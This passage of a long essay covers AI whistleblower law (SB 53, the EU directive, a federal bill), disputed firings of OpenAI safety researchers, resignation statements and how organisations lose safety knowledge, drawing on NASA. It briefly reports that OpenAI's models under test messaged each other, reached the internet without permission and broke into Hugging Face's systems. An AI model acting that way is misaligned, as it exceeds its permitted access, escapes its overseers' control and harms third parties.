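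A covered employee can take her concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids developers from making contracts that prevent such reports. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it had independent reasons. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.5% of the equity that Kokotajlo risked, so the prospect of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

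Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee on its investigation every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. This is weaker than the nuclear regulator's dissent channel, because a company could write "still under review" every month and never explain its decision. Anonymity may also offer little protection, because the act doesn't explicitly forbid the company to look for the author, and in a team of six it would be easy to guess who had complained about the biology test.

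Suppose the lead biology tester works in California for a large frontier developer. She is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. But her warning is that a test understates what a model can do, and a lawyer for the company could argue that a weak test is not itself a specific danger. She may have a better case if the company has published a claim that its tests rule out serious help with biological weapons. She could then report that claim as misleading. She should do this before her last day on 29 January, because it isn't clear that the law protects someone who first speaks up after leaving.

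The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers former staff, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer for helping. Nobody can sign these rights away. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent or obvious danger.

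The EU's whistleblower directive doesn't generally cover reports of acts that are dangerous but lawful, though it does cover acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. This may exclude fewer warnings than it seems to, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an employee can often describe an ignored danger as a breach of that duty. The bigger uncertainty is where the directive applies. It works through the laws of EU countries, so it might not help a tester who works for an American company in San Francisco.

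The federal bill would fit the biology tester's warning best. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an "AI violation" includes a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. She could therefore complain about the company's failure to deal with her warning, even after leaving, and she wouldn't have to show that 50 people might die. The bill would prohibit retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which would probably stop a company from cancelling a whistleblower's vested equity. A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

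Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. The whistleblower protections don't appear to have become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

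### The dismissals of October 2026

The laws above deal with people who report a danger to someone in authority, but a recent dispute at OpenAI began with everyday contact between safety staff and outside experts.

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Mikita Balesni worked on the same problem and on tests for misaligned behaviour. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, like the one the Nimrod team had to produce for its aircraft.

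Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company later told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the messages or the rules in question.

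The researchers gave more detail about what they had heard:

- Korbak said that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody gave him examples or put the reason in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this.
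- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the messages appeared mixed in with her own. She said she had opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October Korbak and two colleagues published the letter they had sent to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In it they denied being the source of an article in The Information about model designs that might be harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had damaged their work, since Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had kept his managers informed. They also said that OpenAI was still writing its rules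 for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it.

Their three main requests were that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that a research leader at OpenAI had already written to staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

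OpenAI also inspected the researchers' own phones, according to reports summarised in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). They had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, on Signal, with messages set to delete automatically. They were suspected of leaking model designs to him, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

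Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many security-conscious people use them routinely. But they make it harder for either side to prove its case, so anyone who discusses work with an outside evaluator would do better to use a channel that keeps a record both organisations can check.

METR may know whether Korbak sent it anything improper, but it declined to comment to NPR. Its silence isn't evidence for either side, since an evaluator that depends on a company for access has reasons to avoid a public quarrel with that company and may owe it confidentiality.

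Nobody disputes that the three talked to outside experts or that Wang opened the email. The open questions are whether secrets left the company, whether its rules were clear at the time, and whether it would have fired less outspoken employees for the same conduct. OpenAI may have evidence of a leak that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. The researchers' account of the rules is more specific than OpenAI's, and a company with clear rules could easily quote them.

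On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The people in the dispute may not legally count as whistleblowers. SB 53 would protect any of them who lost their job for reporting a catastrophic danger to a superior or the attorney general. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists METR or Redwood as a recipient for such reports, and the three say they were doing their jobs, not reporting wrongdoing. Even the federal bill would therefore do little for an employee whose offence was telling an approved evaluator too much. Only the company can fix that, by putting in writing what employees may share with evaluators.

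### What a company can reasonably keep secret

AI developers have secrets that would be dangerous if leaked. A thief with a model's weights could remove its safeguards. A published test question about a pathogen might teach someone what to look up, and would spoil the test. Rivals who learned how a company trains its models might release dangerous abilities sooner. OpenAI had another reason to be nervous in October, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers over the alleged bugging of an executive meeting room. Nobody has reported a link between that case and the three researchers.

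Few warnings need to include sensitive technical details. A former employee can explain that a test misses what a model can do after many attempts, which gives a rival almost nothing, without revealing the prompts that worked, which could help a terrorist. But if a confidentiality agreement treats everything the company hasn't published as equally secret, the former employee must either ask the company's lawyers about every sentence or stay silent.

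Unclear rules probably cause more silence than strict ones. An employee who knows that she may discuss test results with METR, but not model designs, can talk freely about the results. One who has seen colleagues dismissed without explanation may stop talking to METR altogether. The evidence for this effect at OpenAI comes from the people the company fired, who have an interest in making that claim, and nobody has measured the effect.

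The right amount of detail also depends on who receives the warning.

The board should normally hear a warning first, because it can stop a launch and telling its directors doesn't usually reveal a secret to anyone outside the company. But directors may have approved the disputed decision, and they may hear too late. If the biology tester reported the leaked questions through an SB 53 channel in early January, the quarterly summary might not reach the board until the end of March, more than two months after training began. Urgent warnings therefore need a direct route to a named director.

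Reporting to a regulator usually gives an employee the best legal protection. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. But California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything, and the attorney general has no clear mandate when nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI adds that both need access to technical experts. SB 53 doesn't require these authorities to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

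An approved evaluator such as METR is the recipient most likely to understand a technical warning, and it can ask to see the data. But it can't order a company to do anything, and it often needs the company's permission to get access and to publish. It is most useful when the dispute is about facts, such as whether a model can do what a tester fears.

The press has less expertise and can't compel anyone either, but publicity can work quickly. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms within a week of Vox's first article, while the SEC complaint has produced no visible result in more than two years. Journalists may also protect a source's identity better than a small company channel. However, a published secret can't be taken back, and reporters may struggle to tell a serious technical warning from a workplace grudge. An employee should usually try the board and a regulator before giving confidential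 details to a journalist, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

A departing employee shouldn't need to wait before discussing things that aren't secret, such as the existence of an unfair exit agreement. Vox's article about OpenAI's agreement, for example, didn't help thieves or terrorists.

### Terms for a good exit agreement

The biology tester has not signed yet, so she can still ask for changes. These terms would protect the company's real secrets and leave her free to warn people:

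- **Equity:** She keeps all her vested equity and may sell it on the same terms as other former staff, whether or not she signs.
- **Criticism:** She makes no promise to avoid criticising the company. If she and the company later settle a separate dispute, any such promise must bind both sides, end on a fixed date and exclude safety.
- **Secrets:** The agreement lists what she must keep confidential, such as model weights, unreleased designs, test questions, customers' data and unrepaired security flaws. It doesn't cover "all non-public information".
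- **Authorities:** She may report a danger to a regulator, the police or a legislator without telling the company, even if no law has been broken. She may keep any reward.
- **Board and evaluator:** The agreement names one director and one outside evaluator with whom she may discuss listed secrets that bear on a safety concern. The company's contract with the evaluator allows it to listen.
- **Public statements:** She may say why she left, what kind of danger she warned about and whether the company replied. If she isn't sure whether a statement would reveal a listed secret, she can ask a reviewer outside the product departments, who has five working days to identify the exact words at issue.
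- **Open warnings:** A named colleague receives the replies to her warnings and tells her when the company has answered or closed each one.
- **Time and advice:** She has at least 21 days to decide, and the company pays for a lawyer of her choice.
- **Openness:** She may show the agreement to anyone.
- **Successors:** The terms bind any company that buys her employer.

If a departing employee had to keep only a specific list of information confidential, the company would lose some control over its reputation, and she might criticize it unfairly. But it could answer her in public and still sue if she revealed something on the list. A court would also find it easier to enforce a specific list than a vague promise of silence.

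Under these terms, if nobody had answered her by February, she could tell a journalist that the company's biology test may underestimate what its models can do and that her warning had gone unanswered for months. She couldn't publish the questions or the prompts that drew out the dangerous answers, but she could show them to the named evaluator, who could check whether she was right.

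## What resignations, leaks and testimony have preserved

A good exit agreement would let the lead biology tester talk publicly about her unanswered warning, but how much outsiders learned would depend on what she chose to say. She could offer any of these:

- A checkable fact: a manager promised to look at her warning after the launch, and nobody had done so when she left.
- A description of process: the testers had to fit their work around launch dates.
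- A forecast: within three years, a model will help someone make a biological weapon.
- A general alarm: the company is gambling with people's lives.

The best-known accounts by people who left OpenAI and Anthropic contain few checkable claims, which someone with access to the company's records could confirm or refute. A departed employee's successor could also use such claims to work out which warning to look for.

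| Account | Main content | Most specific claim | Visible change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike's thread, May 2024 | Process | His team was short of computing power. | OpenAI formed a safety committee within two weeks, but didn't credit him. |
| William Saunders's Senate testimony, September 2024 | Checkable fact and forecast | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models. | None clearly due to it |
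| Miles Brundage's essay, October 2024 | Process and personal judgement | OpenAI restricted what he could publish. | None |
| Mrinank Sharma's letter, February 2026 | General alarm | None | None |
| Jacob Coxon's thread, September 2026 | Forecast and general alarm | AI executives express more fear in private than in the press. | Colleagues and Anthropic's chief executive publicly agreed with much of it. |
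| David Robinson's essay, October 2026 | Process | He never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aviation or nuclear safety. | None so far |
| Ilya Sutskever's memo, 2023 | Alleged facts, with screenshots | Sam Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". | The board fired Altman, who returned five days later. |

### What people who left OpenAI described

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes Leike as writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike also complained about computing power, which was the most useful part of the thread because reporters could compare it with OpenAI's published promise of 20%.

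Leike also listed about eight subjects that he thought needed much more of the company's effort, including security and monitoring. Few people quoted the list. The Hugging Face break-in came two years later, but that is weak evidence of foresight, because a list that long was likely to include whatever went wrong.

Salib, a law professor, argued that the departures were themselves evidence, because researchers who feared AI would give up jobs at the leading company only if they had concluded that it no longer supported safety work. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Leike gave up less than Salib assumed, since he had joined Anthropic by the end of the month to continue the same research.

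Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI or an auditor could test this claim against the company's security records. Saunders didn't explain how the weaknesses worked, so his testimony would be of little use to someone trying to steal a model.

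He added that AGI could arrive in as little as three years, or by September 2027. A later arrival wouldn't prove him wrong, because he gave three years as the shortest possible time.

Brundage wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. His claim about readiness is too broad for outsiders to check, but he was more specific about publishing. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on what its researchers could publish and thought some limits were reasonable, but the rules had become too tight for him.

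*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported Brundage's exit and another former researcher's allegation that OpenAI had broken copyright law when training its models. A court can decide the copyright allegation, unlike the question of whether the world is ready for AGI.

Brundage was friendly about OpenAI and encouraged his colleagues to keep speaking up. He may have had few complaints, but people who leave on safety grounds have a reason to sound milder than they feel, because a harsh letter could discourage other safety-minded people from taking their old jobs.

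Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI released models, looked for problems and then improved its safeguards, an approach that guaranteed periodic failures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports.

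The departing safety staffer didn't accuse his former OpenAI colleagues of bad faith. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that they were smart and worked hard, but that he had never met one with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or stopping reactors from melting down. If OpenAI employs such people, it could easily have said so. Its spokesperson instead listed improvements to security, monitoring and outside evaluation, and said that the company holds models back when it needs to slow down. These claims may all be true, but they don't address his point about expertise.

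These improvements probably weren't a response to the essay either. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) notes that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had cancelled a model, stopped training its most advanced ones and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and described himself as one of its longest-serving employees. That partly reflects rapid hiring, but it still suggests that few people there can remember why the company made its earlier decisions. His essay preserves only some of what he knew. Readers learn that launches were rushed, but not, for example, which results in the 12 reports he trusted least.

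### Warnings with few specifics

In June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the Right to Warn letter for saying little about what the companies had done. In the New York Times article about the letter, Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo. He said that some staff thought Microsoft hadn't properly tested a new version of GPT-4 before adding it to Bing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the accusations lacked detail.

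Microsoft soon changed its account, telling the Times that it had run some tests in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved them. Kokotajlo's complaint was second-hand and one sentence long, but it named a company, a product and a missing step, so a reporter could ask again. His later estimate of how many AGI safety researchers had left OpenAI was also specific enough to check. Fortune named seven of them besides Schulman, Leike and Sutskever.

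Sharma's letter was far less specific. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). He also wrote that people at Anthropic faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he didn't say which decisions this pressure had affected, so Anthropic had no specific claim to answer.

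Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, objected to its advertising plans in a New York Times essay. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) reports that she thought the plans were incompatible with AI that serves its users. Her prediction might be wrong, but readers could check it against what OpenAI did with advertising.

Coxon reached far more people than any of the others. On 8 September 2026 he posted that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies, but one report said he had joined Anthropic only in July, which would mean he had been there for ten weeks at most when he posted.

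Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger. She also quoted a reporter who said he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. In his favour, she noted that he gave up his Anthropic shares, though this is good evidence only of his sincerity and not of the accuracy of his claims.

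The most informative statement came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and he was well placed to know whether Anthropic had one. His 10% estimate is a personal judgement, and others with similar experience disagree with it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute, put the risk of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

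Coxon's thread made public an opinion already common in private at Anthropic, rather than recovering a forgotten warning. The New York Times saw an internal chat in which a member of staff commented, "This is what we've all been saying", according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Other employees found it easier to speak after the thread appeared.

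In its official reply to CBS, Anthropic said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Four days after the thread, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, but not for the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested. Coxon may have affected the timing, but Amodei also had the summer's break-ins to respond to. Amodei's agreement put him on record, so people can now compare what Anthropic does with what he said, although paddo thinks the agreement changed nothing.

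### The memo behind Altman's dismissal

When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident" it would build safe and beneficial AGI (Fortune, 2024). About six months earlier, he had given the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He may have changed his mind, or thought the company could succeed despite its chief executive. Either way, anyone who relied on his farewell message would not have learned of his most serious concern.

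Much of what the public knows about the memo comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had put screenshots in the memo. He said he got most of them from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. He also acknowledged that he had known some things only second-hand. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he gave the memo's length as 52 pages in the earlier deposition.

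At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever testified that he had prepared the document at the board's request. He said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". Murati said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner, a former director, said the dismissal had no single cause. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

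One of the memo's examples concerned safety. According to a 2025 account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need approval from the safety board shared with Microsoft. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyer, but if the account is accurate, anyone who later had to obtain that board's approval would have wanted to know about the exchange.

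These documents came out through leaks as well as the lawsuit. A forum post, *An OA update*, discussed a press report from early 2024 that Murati had put her concerns in a memo to Altman. In April 2026, the New Yorker described memos by Sutskever and by Amodei, who had also worked at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Unlike leaks, the lawsuit also made the people involved answer questions under oath.

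The trial testimony was still a poor way to preserve a safety record. It came two and a half years after the dismissal, and only because a rich opponent chose to sue. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers asked about what would help him win. A safety tester at OpenAI might have asked which approvals were in doubt and whether anyone had since checked them.

OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to create a record. After Altman returned, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. By OpenAI's account, the firm interviewed dozens of people and looked at more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) pointed out that the summary mentioned a loss of trust without explaining what had caused it.

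WilmerHale apparently never wrote a report. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview about the New Yorker investigation, Farrow said he had confirmed that the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings. The public got a press release of about 800 words. Lawyers presumably have interview notes, and the original documents may still exist. But a future director who wants to know what the review concluded about Murati's evidence will have to ask the people who heard the briefings, if they are still available. NASA's staff, by contrast, can still read the Rogers Commission's findings on Challenger.

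The summary also said that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety. This could be true even if Hagey's account is accurate, because the directors may have been more worried about Altman's honesty than about the model. But someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that the dispute involved a safety approval.

### Does going public keep a warning alive?

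A company can lose or hide a warning in an internal folder, but it can't delete an essay in The Atlantic or a thread that millions of people have copied. The copies are often incomplete, though. Bot Mutiny couldn't open Robinson's essay and took its quotations from another news site. People mostly repeat the striking lines, so Leike's list of neglected subjects is less well known than his phrase "shiny products". Some retellings also introduce errors. Salib left out the words "to date", which limited OpenAI's 20% promise.

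The accounts are scattered across social media, court records and newspapers, so somebody also has to collect them. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published one such collection, the OpenAI Files. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as covering both Altman's leadership and safety failures. Such a collection can help a journalist or legislator, but it can only include what people have already made public.

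Most of the accounts also came too late to affect the decisions they described. Robinson published his after finishing the reports for 12 launches, and Saunders testified after leaving. The accounts gave one side of the story, and the companies usually answered with general statements about their commitment to safety. Readers had to choose whom to believe without the records that might have settled the matter.

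Public criticism can also make executives defensive. In 2023 Altman reportedly tried to remove Toner from OpenAI's board because she had co-written an academic paper he considered too critical of the company. Platformer described a pattern at technology companies in which staff speak out and the company then breaks up their team and calls the team's work everyone's responsibility. That is a journalist's generalisation from a few cases, and the teams were often losing support before anyone spoke out. Leaders can also respond to criticism by agreeing with it, as Anthropic's did with Coxon.

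In the clearest documented change, OpenAI withdrew the terms of its exit agreements within a week of Vox's report on them. The report included the contract's wording, former employees could confirm it, and OpenAI could fix the problem easily by sending some letters. The Right to Warn letter had a less direct effect. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cited news coverage of it when they wrote to Altman about safety. Legislators have since proposed or passed some of the protections it asked for, though they might have done so without the letter.

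The accounts by Brundage, Sharma and Robinson have had no visible effect on their companies. They may have changed minds in ways that aren't publicly visible, however, and Robinson published his only in October 2026. Seven accounts and one set of contracts are too few to prove that specific claims work better than general ones. The exit agreements were also easier to change than a company's culture, however well Robinson documented it.

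The biology tester could make her account more useful by including the date of her email, the job title of the manager who replied and the promise he made, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. A senator, a director or her successor could then ask the company for that email and ask what it had done in response since the launch.

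## Keeping records and bringing old warnings back when they matter

A senator can obtain the biology tester's email only if the company still has it. The people who inherit her work also need to learn of the warning when they make a decision it affects, and they won't search for something they have never heard of. In the summer of 2026, some people at OpenAI noticed a serious problem early, but the leaders who could have used that knowledge weeks later didn't have it.

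### Six weeks at OpenAI

In May and June 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing new models, some of them communicated with each other and reached the internet without permission. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had three opportunities to respond before the break-in at Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw signs of both problems.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and recognised that the models were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
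- On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, staff opened a security incident. The leaders responsible for it didn't know about the messages or why they mattered. Staff repaired the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The models got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own tests until 20 July.

The July incident came only eight days after the June alert, so staff turnover probably had little to do with the failure. OpenAI hasn't explained why the leaders didn't know. The team that noticed the problem in May may never have written it down, or may have reported it somewhere security staff didn't look. Or the report may have been easy to find, but nobody had the job of connecting it with the later alerts.

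Knowing the history might have changed the response. Repairing the server made sense if the server was the problem, but the models were back on the internet by 8 July. Someone who knew what had happened since May would have had more reason to suspect the models themselves and delay the next test. This is an inference, but OpenAI partly supports it. The company wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". As the blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out, OpenAI wrote only that they "could have" done so in the full technical report. That wording leaves open whether anyone made a mistake.

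OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. These measures might well have stopped the test on 27 June. But OpenAI's published incident-handling plan covers escalating new alerts much more than showing responders the old ones, which the leaders lacked on 5 July.

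### What NASA had forgotten by 2003

NASA had much longer to forget the lessons of the Challenger accident. Seventeen years after it, on 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch and damaged its heat protection.

NASA made many of the changes that the Rogers Commission recommended after Challenger, but managers later undid them, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). For example, NASA gave contractors more of the work while cutting the staff who supervised those contractors. Foam loss had also become routine, much as O-ring damage had. Foam had come off one part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures.

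Before the Challenger accident, the booster engineers had written a series of increasingly worried documents, but the Columbia board found nothing similar about foam. A better archive would therefore have helped less than one might expect.

NASA did have one recent event to recall, from October 2002, when a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers at the review before the next flight accepted a weak argument that it was safe to continue, and nobody at the review before Columbia's flight mentioned the strike. After foam hit Columbia, when the shuttle was already in orbit, the chair of the mission management team asked to see the argument and admitted in an email that it was "lousy".

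A reorganisation had made things worse. Boeing's engineers used a program called Crater to estimate debris damage. Boeing had recently moved this work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme had assessed the move in October 2002 and predicted extra risk until the end of 2003. NASA and its main contractor wrote a transition plan but didn't fully carry it out.

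Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the debris analysis without guidance from the engineers in Huntington Beach, California. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris that the Crater model could reliably handle, and nobody asked the Huntington Beach engineers for help. NASA had foreseen almost exactly this danger in an assessment three months earlier, but apparently nobody thought of it when the new team got its first serious job.

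The board contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, the programme that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. Naval Reactors records the reasons for every technical requirement, and its director serves for at least eight years. Since 1996 it had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people. NASA had no comparable training on its own accidents, though some of its senior managers had recently attended the Navy's seminar on Challenger.

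Naval Reactors had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The seminar can't explain most of that record, because the Navy had been running reactors for four decades before the seminar began. But it is an easy way to make sure people hear about a failure that happened before they arrived.

Embarrassment may have discouraged NASA from doing the same. In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) quoted the board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, as saying that NASA felt that raising past failures "tarnishes employees". The Department of Energy concluded instead, in slides about the accident, that organisations should teach their failures however painful the memory, and learn from small incidents before a large one happens.

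### A database that few people used

NASA also had a central collection of lessons, the Lessons Learned Information System, which began on paper in 1992 and went online two years later. The General Accounting Office surveyed managers for *NASA*, an audit published a year before Columbia's last flight. Most couldn't identify a lesson that had helped their project. According to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002), only 23% had ever entered a lesson. Managers were busy, found the database hard to search, and didn't like discussing their mistakes.

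NASA required managers to share lessons regularly, but the Columbia board described the agency's lessons database as "strictly voluntary". Perhaps nobody enforced the requirement.

NASA made the database easier to search after the audit, but ten years later auditors found that it still had problems. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) covered 28 projects launched since 2005. Sixteen of their managers had used the database, and twelve had contributed to it. Some of those who hadn't used it thought the lessons were out of date or irrelevant to their projects. The 2012 figures aren't directly comparable with the 23%, because the earlier survey covered many more managers.

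NASA had also weakened its rules. Until 2007, managers had to supply lessons throughout a project. After that, they could wait until the end, when they would have forgotten some details and many colleagues would have moved on.

Funding made little difference to how many lessons NASA centers contributed. From 2008 to 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, or $2,000 per lesson. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, or $94,000 per lesson, though some of that money paid for agency-wide work. NASA's chief engineer still considered the database worth its cost but admitted it wasn't working as intended.

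Six of NASA's ten centres also didn't link the lessons to their management or engineering standards. This may have been the most damaging mistake, because engineers have to consult the standards to do their jobs. A lesson attached to the relevant standard will reach them even if they don't know to look for it.

### How fast organisations forget

Researchers who measure forgetting usually start from a simple equation:

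Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here Kₜ is the organisation's stock of knowledge this month, λ is the share of last month's stock it retains, and qₜ is new experience, such as the number of ships it built or tests it ran.

Suppose a team runs 10 tests a month and λ is 0.95. Its knowledge levels off at 200 units, because at that point the team loses 10 units a month (5% of 200) and gains 10. If the company dissolves the team and nobody runs the tests, 190 units remain after one month and about 108 after a year. Half is gone after about 13.5 months (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95).

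Researchers can't observe K directly, so they infer it from how long the work takes. Imagine two shipyards that have each built 100 identical ships at the same pace, but one has since been idle for a year. If organisations never forgot, both would need the same number of hours for the next ship. The more extra hours the idle yard needs, the lower λ must be.

In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this method to the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard retained about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next, and staff turnover didn't seem to explain the loss. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner production, C. Lanier Benkard estimated that the company retained about 96% a month. Lockheed had needed more labour per aircraft after it cut production in the 1970s, which is hard to explain if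 experience only accumulates.

| | Retained each month | Left after a year | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote and colleagues) | 75% | 3% | 2.4 months |
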